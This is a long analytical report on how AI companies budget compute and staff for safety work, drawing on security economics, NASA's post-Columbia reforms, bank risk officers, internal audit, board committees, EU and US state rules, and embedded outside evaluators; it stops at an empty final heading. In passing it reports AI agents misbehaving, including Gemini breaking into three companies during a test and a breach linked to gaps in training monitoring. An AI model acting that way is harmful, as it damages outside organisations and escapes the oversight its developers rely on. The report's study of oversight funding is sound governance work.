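In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter on pacing, Fortune (2026) reported. At OpenAI, researchers' safety concerns led the company to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to KTVU. That decision shows that staff can persuade leaders to take an expensive step, but it came after two months of bad publicity about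 OpenAI's agents. A researcher who had the same concerns a year earlier might have had less success.

The effect of public scrutiny is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents, because the incidents caused most of the scrutiny. But Google's case shows that scrutiny has some effect of its own. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Leaders who expect such questions from reporters, customers or officials have a reason to fund work that would give them better answers.

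The share listings could have pushed leaders in either direction, because a company that wants to sell shares needs to look safe but also to grow fast. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Amodei published his essay 11 days later, too late to help sell them. He admitted that holding back models had led to "costly delays", and Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet the shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published. One day's trading doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but an executive who claims that the market would punish any slowdown now has to explain that rise.

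The breach remains the best explanation for why OpenAI shifted compute when it did, since staff had reportedly made the same point for months with less effect. Anthropic's delay came four months after its own incidents and has too many possible causes for outsiders to pick one. It would help to know when someone at Anthropic first proposed the delay. If the proposal dates from before July, and leadership first rejected it and then accepted it, that would suggest the incidents mattered more than Amodei implied.

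After Anthropic's August slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His point also applies to budgets, because a team can't plan a year of research around resources that leaders grant in response to something going wrong.

### Recruits and customers

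Amodei has described another way to persuade leaders, which relies on job candidates who chose a rival company. Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He wrote in his November essay that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He said customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

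A safety team at one of those companies could use this in a budget request. Leaders know how many candidates refused their offers, and because the best researchers are scarce, losing three of them may worry an executive more than a long report on risk would. However, the blog thezvi, which quotes the passage, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision and give the other company a false idea of what recruits want. Candidates can also respond only to what they have heard of, so a company could win them over with a well-publicised policy while its unglamorous work on test environments stays short of staff.

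Commercial benefit is easier to measure. If a better filter blocks fewer harmless requests, a company can count the complaints before and after. If a large customer won't sign a contract without an independent security assessment, the sales team will support the safety team's request to fund one. Safety teams can use this kind of argument to get funding for a lot of useful work, but it doesn't justify research into risks that customers don't know about or don't bear.

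### What corporate security can teach

Heads of computer security have long had to ask for money to prevent events that may never happen. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, sets out the standard model of how much a company should spend on security.

Gordon and Loeb model a company that decides once how much to spend protecting one set of information. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. Spending an amount z reduces that chance to S(z, v). The company's net gain is [v − S(z, v)]L − z, and it should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company is risk-neutral, that the size of the loss is fixed, and that each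 extra dollar helps less than the one before. For two broad families of S, they show that the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

The 37% limit, a popular rule of thumb, doesn't always hold. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other functions satisfying the same assumptions can justify spending up to half of the expected loss, and that slightly looser assumptions can raise the limit to nearly 100%. Gordon and Loeb also said that their model wasn't meant for catastrophic losses, which many AI safety teams worry about most.

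Even where the model applies, the best amount to spend depends heavily on the probability of a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and, as in one of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions, spending z million dollars divides its probability by 0.1z + 1. If the probability without further spending is 10%, the best amount to spend is $90 million. If it is 1%, the best amount is about $22 million, and if it is 0.1%, the best amount is nothing. Experts on AI risk disagree about the probability by more than a factor of 100, so an executive can check all of the arithmetic in such a request and still not know whether to grant it.

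Who bears the loss matters just as much. If the chance is 1% but outsiders would bear $9 billion of the $10 billion loss, a leader who counts only the company's share should again spend nothing. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to include losses to outsiders and found that companies spend too little when they ignore those losses.

In the model's other family of functions, spending does little good when an attack is almost certain to succeed, so the company should concentrate on information that is moderately vulnerable. If L is $100 million, then with one set of numbers the first million dollars reduces the expected loss by $3.3 million when the initial chance of a successful attack is 50%, but by only $0.5 million when it is 95%. A leader who thinks that nobody knows how to control a very capable model could use the same reasoning to give alignment research nothing.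 Insisting on how bad the danger is would only strengthen that leader's case, so the safety team would have to show that the money makes a difference, for example with a small trial.

Security chiefs seem to make little use of such calculations. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Tyler Moore, Scott Dynes and Frederick Chang interviewed 40 executives and managers responsible for security. Most said senior management supported them and their budgets were growing. They seldom justified spending by its financial return, and instead used published frameworks, which list the protections a well-run company should have, to find weaknesses, rank them and explain them to executives. Requirements from regulators, practice at similar companies and well-publicised breaches at other companies also helped their case.

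A security framework works rather like a safety case that names its gaps, because both show an executive what is missing. The executive only has to see that the company lacks a protection that its peers have and independent experts recommend, without estimating the chance of an attack. AI safety teams have less to point to, because the companies wrote most of their safety frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did. Security chiefs could also show executives a long record of breaches at other companies, while AI safety teams had nothing comparable until 2026.

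The interviews are limited evidence because the security chiefs were describing their own success, and boards were unusually attentive at the time, not long after attackers stole the card details of about 40 million customers of the US retailer Target in 2013. But many of the chiefs also reported that it was harder to hire qualified people than to get money, a problem AI companies share. A safety team that wins approval for 20 positions may wait a year to fill them. Anthropic avoided much of that delay by moving engineers who already knew its systems, which only leadership could order.

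## Which internal arrangements protect safety budgets?

A safety team that gets its chips by persuading executives has to do so again at the next budget round, when the executives may be different. A company can make safety resources less dependent on these negotiations, for example by setting chips aside in advance or by letting someone outside the budget process intervene. AI companies have published little about how well such arrangements work. The most useful evidence comes from NASA and banks, which have also had to decide whether safety and risk staff should get their funding from the people whose work they check.

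### Reserving a share for safety

A reserved budget consists of resources that leadership sets aside for one purpose and promises not to move to another. The best-known proposal for AI is that major technology companies and public funders should spend at least one third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023) made it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024.

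The paper gives no calculation behind the one third. It describes the amount as comparable to spending on capabilities, and mentions an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The figure is therefore a judgement about priorities. It would pay for a broad range of work, including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias, and building defences against attacks that use AI. Anthropic's reported 6% is less than a fifth of the proposed share, but it covers only compute, and for a narrower range of work.

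A fixed share of compute removes several distortions of quarterly bargaining. The team doesn't have to guess how much compute is spare, and it gains nothing by padding its requests, because they can't change the amount. If it halves the compute a test needs, it keeps what it saved. It can also hire someone for a year-long project knowing the compute will be available. A company can keep this kind of promise if it wants to. Anthropic, for example, says it reserves a minimum of compute for model development even when customers don't get enough.

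The main objection is that a share isn't tied to need. One third of a large company's R&D budget might be far more than its safety researchers could use well this year, and they would still have a strong incentive to spend it. The leaders of the invented company with 2,000 employees could also deliver a promised sixfold increase in safety's share of spending by relabelling existing work, without buying any chips. A minimum can also become a maximum, because an executive who has provided the promised share can cite it when refusing further requests.

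Lending idle chips could reduce the waste. Suppose a team has 100 reserved chips and needs 60 in quiet quarters and 140 in quarters with a release. If the two alternate, the team has 40 chips idle one quarter and is 40 short the next. If it lends the idle 40 in exchange for 40 extra the next quarter, the same reserve covers both quarters. But every team is busy in a release quarter, so leadership will be tempted to delay returning the chips just when the safety team needs them.

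Reserving chips for safety also leaves fewer for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The baseline assumes that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. Under that assumption, moving three percentage points from capability research to safety would give safety 60% more compute and slow capability research by only about 3%.

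If a company takes chips for safety work from customer services, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it takes them from capability research, safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that once capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, customers lose less service if the chips come from that research. One leading company spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts, so such a company should probably take the chips from capability research.

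Timing also matters, because a safety team with a constant share of fast-growing compute gets most of it late. If compute doubles every six months, as in the model, 5% of it after 18 months is eight times as many chips as 5% at the start. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage, so Gan recommends giving safety more compute relative to customers early on. On one reading, OpenAI's 20% pledge does the opposite by leaving most of the compute to the final year.

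In the cases Gan tested, a company loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. That exception matters because companies can most easily relabel work that serves both purposes. The results also depend on assumed risks. The main scenario, for example, assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. The results are therefore more useful for comparing ways to fund safety than for choosing a percentage.

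### Making risky work pay for its own checks

A company can instead tie safety resources to the activity that creates the risk, as in the earlier rule of 0.2 units of monitoring for each unit monitored, and charge the team that wants to do the work. Research teams then pay for monitoring from their own budgets, which gives them a reason to choose work that is easier to monitor. A fixed share gives them no such reason, because a dangerous run costs them the same as a harmless one.

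A company can break a promise to fund monitoring adequately without anyone deciding to break it. The program that assigns chips to jobs could instead block any run unless the compute to monitor it was also available. Leadership could still override the block, but someone would have to make that decision, and the system could record it.

The rule protects safety budgets only for the activities it lists. A rule that applied only to released models would have missed the gap in monitoring during training that OpenAI staff reportedly warned about before the Hugging Face breach. Research teams will also argue that their work belongs in a category that requires less safety spending. The rule doesn't provide for research into dangers that no current activity has revealed, so the two arrangements work best together. In the invented budget of 120 units, leadership could reserve the 40 for research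 and let the 80 for monitoring and evaluations rise and fall with the amount of covered activity.

### Who safety staff report to

A safety team's reporting line determines who hears its requests and what other priorities that person has. At OpenAI, the reporting line has changed twice in 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, Sam Altman told staff in March that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on supply chains, data centres and raising capital. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a second-hand account of the same report, adds that safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president.

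In July, Chen placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese was already vice-president of research and head of alignment, according to a Wired report reposted by fast-feed. So in about four months the safety teams went from reporting to the chief executive to reporting to a vice-president, who presumably reports to Chen.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Chen told staff safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This argument is reasonable for budgets too, because a research manager can judge a request for chips from the experiments and can sometimes grant it from a flexible pool without asking anyone. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender can convey more when the two sides want similar things, which also supports placing safety teams within research.

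Critics countered that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, according to The Next Web. If Glaese's superiors judge her on research progress, every chip she gives to safety leaves her with less compute for the work they judge. Requests are also more likely to be dropped when they go through more managers. If each of three managers forwards 80% of them, only about half reach the top, and the executives there may never learn about the rest. Altman's direct oversight avoided this problem, though nobody has shown that safety teams got more compute under it.

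The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team also raises the question of who holds the budget. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides agree on much of the arrangement, in which separate senior staff are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. If Saachi Jain, the head of safety, controls the chips and positions for all these areas, she can compare their needs and make one request. If these staff draw on the budgets of several other teams, each competes with different projects, and nobody may notice that the total for safety has shrunk.

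Frequent turnover weakens any reporting line because each successor has to learn which requests matter and which earlier promises still stand. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams among the summer's departures.

### What NASA changed after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Safety offices depended largely on the shuttle programme for their money, which weakened them as independent advisers. They also could do too little detailed analysis of their own, so others in meetings usually knew more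 than they did.

After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a headquarters safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the Columbia accident board later found that it mainly handled policy and advice and didn't direct the shuttle programme's safety work.

The board therefore recommended changing both how safety work was funded and who made safety decisions. A new technical authority would control the shuttle's technical standards, including all exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's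 safety staff. Managers can ignore analyses from well-funded safety staff who lack the power to decide, while staff who have that power but no money have to rely on the programme's analysis when they use it.

NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, funded by headquarters, to do independent tests and analysis, and made its chief engineer the independent technical authority in 2005. An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, accepted NASA's plan for the authority that August, though seven of its members added a statement that sharply criticised NASA's leadership. NASA soon revised the design. Its project rules now divide technical authority among engineering, safety, and crew health, and require that the people who hold it be funded independently of the programmes they oversee.

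The separation proved hard to maintain. In *Integration Approach Presents Challenges to Oversight and Independence* (2017), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programmes for NASA's new Moon rocket, crew capsule and launch site. NASA had kept its rule on independence, but the GAO found that two people with engineering and safety roles in those programmes were also responsible for independent oversight of the same areas. The GAO cited the Columbia investigation and recommended that NASA end the practice.

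Anthropic made a similar choice in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". This is unusually explicit authority over safety resources for an AI company. But Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, who also had a large stake in the company's research. His seniority probably helped him get resources when he asked for them, but his appointment also meant that nobody independent of the research leadership decided whether to ask.

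The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence of whether NASA's reforms worked. NASA lost two crews in the shuttle's first 113 missions and none in the 22 that followed, but even at the earlier rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two thirds. The reviews are better evidence, and they support independent funding more clearly than any particular structure. NASA could ground the shuttle for two and a half years without losing customers to a competitor, an advantage AI companies lack.

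Studies of banks offer some statistical evidence on reporting lines. Vincent Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than the chief executive had better returns during the 2007–08 financial crisis. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that large US banks with stronger risk management, measured partly by the seniority and pay of the chief risk officer, had taken less extreme risks before the crisis. Careful banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers may account for only part of these differences.

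Since 2014, US rules have required the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An AI company could copy this by keeping its head of safety close to research but having the board approve that person's budget, pay and dismissal. The arrangement doesn't work if the post is vacant. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022 and failed the following March.

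### Sharing capacity data

A safety team will struggle to decide how many research chips to request when it doesn't know how many are available. Leadership could show one or two of the team's members the capacity forecast, the release calendar and the commitments it has already made to other teams. In the earlier example of a hidden budget, knowing how much was spare doubled the team's average grant. Leadership wouldn't have to reveal how much it would pay for safety work, information that Miller and Moe showed a budget-seeking team could exploit.

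There is little evidence that this works in AI companies. Krishna Rao said that teams at Anthropic discuss their competing uses for compute together, which suggests that safety staff there may hear some of the other teams' requests. He didn't say whether they see the totals.

Companies have good reasons to keep capacity data from competitors, and once a company has listed shares, the data could be valuable to traders too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to give auditors sensitive information that would also suit a safety team, including tiered access, time-limited access, and a secure room from which nobody can take copies. Safety staff could still reasonably prefer not to see data such as the chip forecast, after OpenAI cited the handling of confidential information in its October dismissals.

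Leadership can also share data that is of little use to the safety team. A three-month-old forecast may not reflect a delay to a data centre. A total capacity figure is misleading if it includes chips that leadership has already promised to a large training run. The team needs to know how much capacity remains after those promises, and when it will hear about changes.

### Written refusals and appeals

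While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the damaged wing. Managers didn't pursue the requests, partly because they had come through unusual channels and nobody had shown that the images were required. According to the investigation board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove that it is safe. The safety staff at the meetings were largely passive.

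NASA now has a formal process for dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions, and their reasons and recommendations, then take the document to the next level of management. If they still disagree, the dispute can go up to the agency's administrator. This gives junior engineers an accepted way to take a disagreement above their manager, and senior officials receive both arguments instead of one side's summary.

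An AI company could apply this to budgets by requiring a written reason for each large refusal. The team's best response depends on the reason:

| Reason for refusal | What the team can do next |
|---|---|
| No chips are available | Ask for a later date or a smaller amount |
| Another project is worth more | Appeal to someone above both projects |
| The cost looks too high | Show records from earlier work |
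| The risk looks too small | Propose a cheap trial |

If executives reject a safety team's request without explaining why in writing, the team may ask for less when executives wanted more evidence, or gather more evidence when the company lacked chips. Written reasons also let a reviewer question patterns, such as leadership refusing ten requests for lack of capacity and approving a large product project the next day.

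If safety teams could appeal every refusal, they would just bargain with more senior leaders instead. Suppose a team has ten refused requests and may appeal only two. Its choice shows leadership which two matter most to the team, even if it would call all ten urgent. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that rationing people's claims across many similar decisions can largely remove the incentive to exaggerate. This result depends on having many independent decisions, and a safety team may have only a few large ones each year, so the effect would be weaker.

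The reviewer has to be someone who didn't make or influence the original decision, and requests for monitoring need an answer within days. Fear or the company's lawyers can stop appeals altogether. If something goes wrong, a memo refusing money for a safety test could become evidence in a lawsuit, so executives may prefer to refuse over the phone or give only vague reasons. A company that wants useful records would have to treat refusals with written reasons as normal, since most refusals will be sensible when chips are short.

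### Internal audit

A board's outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports to it on how large the risks are.

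Auditors can check whether a safety team received what leadership promised, whether work labelled as safety is really safety work, and whether a test was smaller than planned because compute ran out. They normally have no authority to give the team chips. Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, which would let researchers take complaints about resources to someone outside the management chain.

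Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of a company's governance. Model audits measure dangers most directly but cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper, stay current longer and cause little delay. An audit of budgets would be mostly a governance audit, though it would also need the logs that record which jobs used which chips. They cite a figure that major models have appeared roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could report a shortage after three more models had been released. A short quarterly check of promised against delivered compute would catch the shortage sooner and take the safety team much less work than a full audit.

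The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls, less fraud and better financial performance, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He found no sign in public information that leading AI developers had an internal audit function. He also warns that senior managers can capture auditors, and that audits are limited by the auditors' ability to recognise poor practice. Few auditors would know whether 50 chips are enough for an experiment on deception, so a company might need to bring in outside specialists.

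Executives could underfund an internal audit team as easily as a safety team. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2017 standards describe an audit function as independent when the board approves its budget and its head's appointment, removal and pay. The board is also supposed to ask whether anyone has limited the auditors' scope or resources. An AI company's board could ask its head of safety the same question in private every quarter.

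### Boards and trustees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has become much more powerful since its creation in May 2024. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman sat on the committee (OpenAI, 2024). By November 2025 it was a four-person panel, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that could halt releases it considered unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). The committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company.

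Two state attorneys general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring that October. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Under the conditions listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit gets operational support and access to the company's employees. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

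The published terms don't mention a safety budget, but the committee can require measures to reduce risk. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports Kolter's court testimony that the committee has delayed releases. If a release has to wait for a test, executives have the same reason to find the chips as they do under a safety threshold. The committee can't easily use this power for long-term research that no release depends on, and it is unlikely to stop a launch because a small team is 20 chips short. The rule about considering only the mission is similarly limited, because it binds directors, while heads of research make most decisions about chips.

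The committee also needs to hear about shortages. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI for the US government. He is better placed than most directors to judge whether an experiment needs more compute. Because the committee can speak to employees directly, he could ask the safety leads what they had wanted to do but couldn't. It isn't publicly known whether the committee asks such questions or sees regular figures on safety compute.

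Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct influence over the budget. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they can elect and remove some of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to eventually choose a majority of the board. They could therefore appoint directors who would insist on adequate resources for safety, but that could take months. Anthropic also said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

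| Position or body | Published power over safety | Power over resources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards and halt releases | Indirect, by making a release wait for the work |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes some directors | Indirect, through the directors it chooses |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, in the 2024 policy | Approves relevant training and release decisions | Oversees whether resources are sufficient |
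| Internal audit, as Schuett proposes it | Reports to the board on risk management | None, but can report a shortage |
| NASA's technical authorities | Approve exceptions to technical standards | Have funding independent of the programmes |

None of the AI bodies in the table is publicly known to have money or chips that it can give to a safety team. A board could create a small reserve by holding back, for example, 1% of the company's compute and letting its safety committee grant it on appeal. A team that lost an argument with the head of research could then appeal to the committee, which would see directly what executives were refusing. Executives could respond by sending every safety request to the committee and cutting the ordinary safety budget by the same amount. To prevent that, the board would have to compare the ordinary safety budget from one quarter to the next, using figures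 that someone outside the research leadership had checked.

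## What can laws and outside evaluators add?

A board that protects a safety budget can later withdraw that protection. Laws and outside evaluators depend less on the goodwill of one company's leaders, but most AI rules now in force cover disclosure rather than spending. The European Union has the clearest rule on compute for safety work.

### The EU's resource measure

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Developers can meet these duties by following a code of practice, whose chapter on severe risks is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). They can also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in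 2025, while xAI signed only the severe-risk chapter and Meta refused to sign.

Under Measure 8.2, signatories promise that their management bodies will "oversee the allocation of resources" to the people responsible for systemic risks. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and the measure explicitly lists compute ("computational resources") alongside human resources, financial resources, and access to information and knowledge. Access to information is also useful to a safety team that can't see the release calendar. But the measure sets no amount or share of resources, and the code defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

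An appendix is more specific about teams that run model evaluations. It entitles them to adequate staffing and engineering support, and to "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long, parallel and repeated runs. It also describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The safety team in the earlier example, which received a model two weeks before release, had half that time.

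The code also includes a model division of responsibilities, in which at least one senior executive supports and monitors risk management without also running research or products. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, presumably wouldn't qualify, though OpenAI could give the role to someone else or show in another way that its arrangements are adequate.

Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI normally have to give the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the EU market. The report describes the "access and other resources" their evaluation teams received, and only national security laws can justify redactions. The office can also ask for records of "key decisions" in a company's risk management, which could include a decision to refuse chips for a safety test. The public sees much less, because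 the published summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act by demanding information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require a compute budget for safety. To fine a company over a shortage of compute, the Commission would probably have to show that the shortage had prevented the company from evaluating its model or reducing the risks properly.

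The AI Office knows less than leadership or the safety team about how much compute a test needs, but it can compare companies. Suppose two developers release similar models, and one gives its evaluators 40,000 chip-hours while the other gives them 5,000. Even without knowing the right number, the office can ask the second company to explain the difference. But the required description doesn't have to include figures, and it covers what the team received, not what it requested. The second company could truthfully describe its 5,000 chip-hours without mentioning that its evaluators had asked for 40,000.

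### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Companies that develop the most compute-intensive models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law doesn't require outside audits, but developers must explain in the reports what part outside evaluators played.

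SB 53 sets no minimum for safety staff or compute. But a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise there to fund a certain test would be enforceable. Companies can avoid this by making no such promise. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi concludes that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is about five hours' revenue for the model in the earlier example that would earn $5 million a day.

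The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. A shortage of 40 chips usually wouldn't qualify as either. A researcher would have a much better case if the shortage had led the company to skip a test it promised in its framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell their officers and directors about those reports at least quarterly.

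New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't set a safety budget or require audits. It has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. That office could be well placed to collect figures on safety resources, if it chooses to ask for them.

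Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported in early 2026, as a transparency law like the other two. Such laws require companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He doesn't mention a starting date or any rules on budgets, audits or whistleblowers, but he was briefly listing laws that Anthropic had supported, not explaining their terms.

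### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its main terms. Each company agrees to have "robust internal controls" on its models during training and deployment, to "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed, and to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls. The internal team and the external auditor or evaluator will both send reports to an independent committee of the board.

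None of the quoted terms mentions budgets, headcount or compute. The closest is "empower", which could mean giving the team enough staff and compute or only giving it authority. A company could presumably comply with a three-person team that checks a small sample of the controls.

The board committee is more promising, because it is supposed to hear directly from the teams that operate the controls. A safety lead could tell the committee that the monitoring system covered only 60% of training runs because there weren't enough chips. The committee has agreed to make sure the company fixes the problems it hears about, so it would have to ask leadership for a remedy. But this works only if the report reaches the committee without research executives removing the mention of the chip shortage.

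The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. They could use those meetings to adopt a common format for reporting safety compute, which would make their figures easier to compare.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI had already tried a limited version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers' OpenAI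 devices never left the premises.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and other internal material, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this access falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, though he welcomes the choice of partners. Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

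| Arrangement | Size | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two researchers for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad public summary, with redactions the evaluators couldn't disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
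| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Tools roughly comparable to those of the risk assessment teams | Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, and METR can describe what it removed |

An evaluator checking a safety budget would need the team's request, leadership's decision, and the log of chips the team received. Suppose a team asks for 100 chips for ten weeks, and leadership approves 80, but the chips arrive four weeks late. In those ten weeks, the team gets 480 of the 1,000 chip-weeks it requested, or 48%, although leadership can accurately say it approved 80%.

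An outside evaluator with the same access as an employee may still not see the information leadership uses to decide on these requests, because safety staff usually can't see it either. The evaluator could establish that executives refused a request, citing a shortage of chips, but not whether any chips were available. To check that at Anthropic, METR would need some of the information the company's chief financial officer sees. OpenAI's published list of material for assessors doesn't mention budget records.

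Interviews could fill some of the gaps, particularly about requests that staff never made. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim. OpenAI's safety staff may also be wary of outside evaluators after the October dismissals, which involved contact with outside safety groups.

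An evaluator paid by the company it assesses also has a conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would have a lot to lose by reporting that Anthropic's executives were giving a safety team too few chips.

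Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages $200 million a year each, which may be less than Anthropic already spends on safety. The earlier estimate suggested that safety work used about 3% of Anthropic's compute. If so, its share of the company's computing and infrastructure costs was about $270 million in the first half of 2026, not counting salaries. Unless the pledge excludes existing work, Anthropic could meet it while cutting its safety budget.

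### What Amodei wants in law

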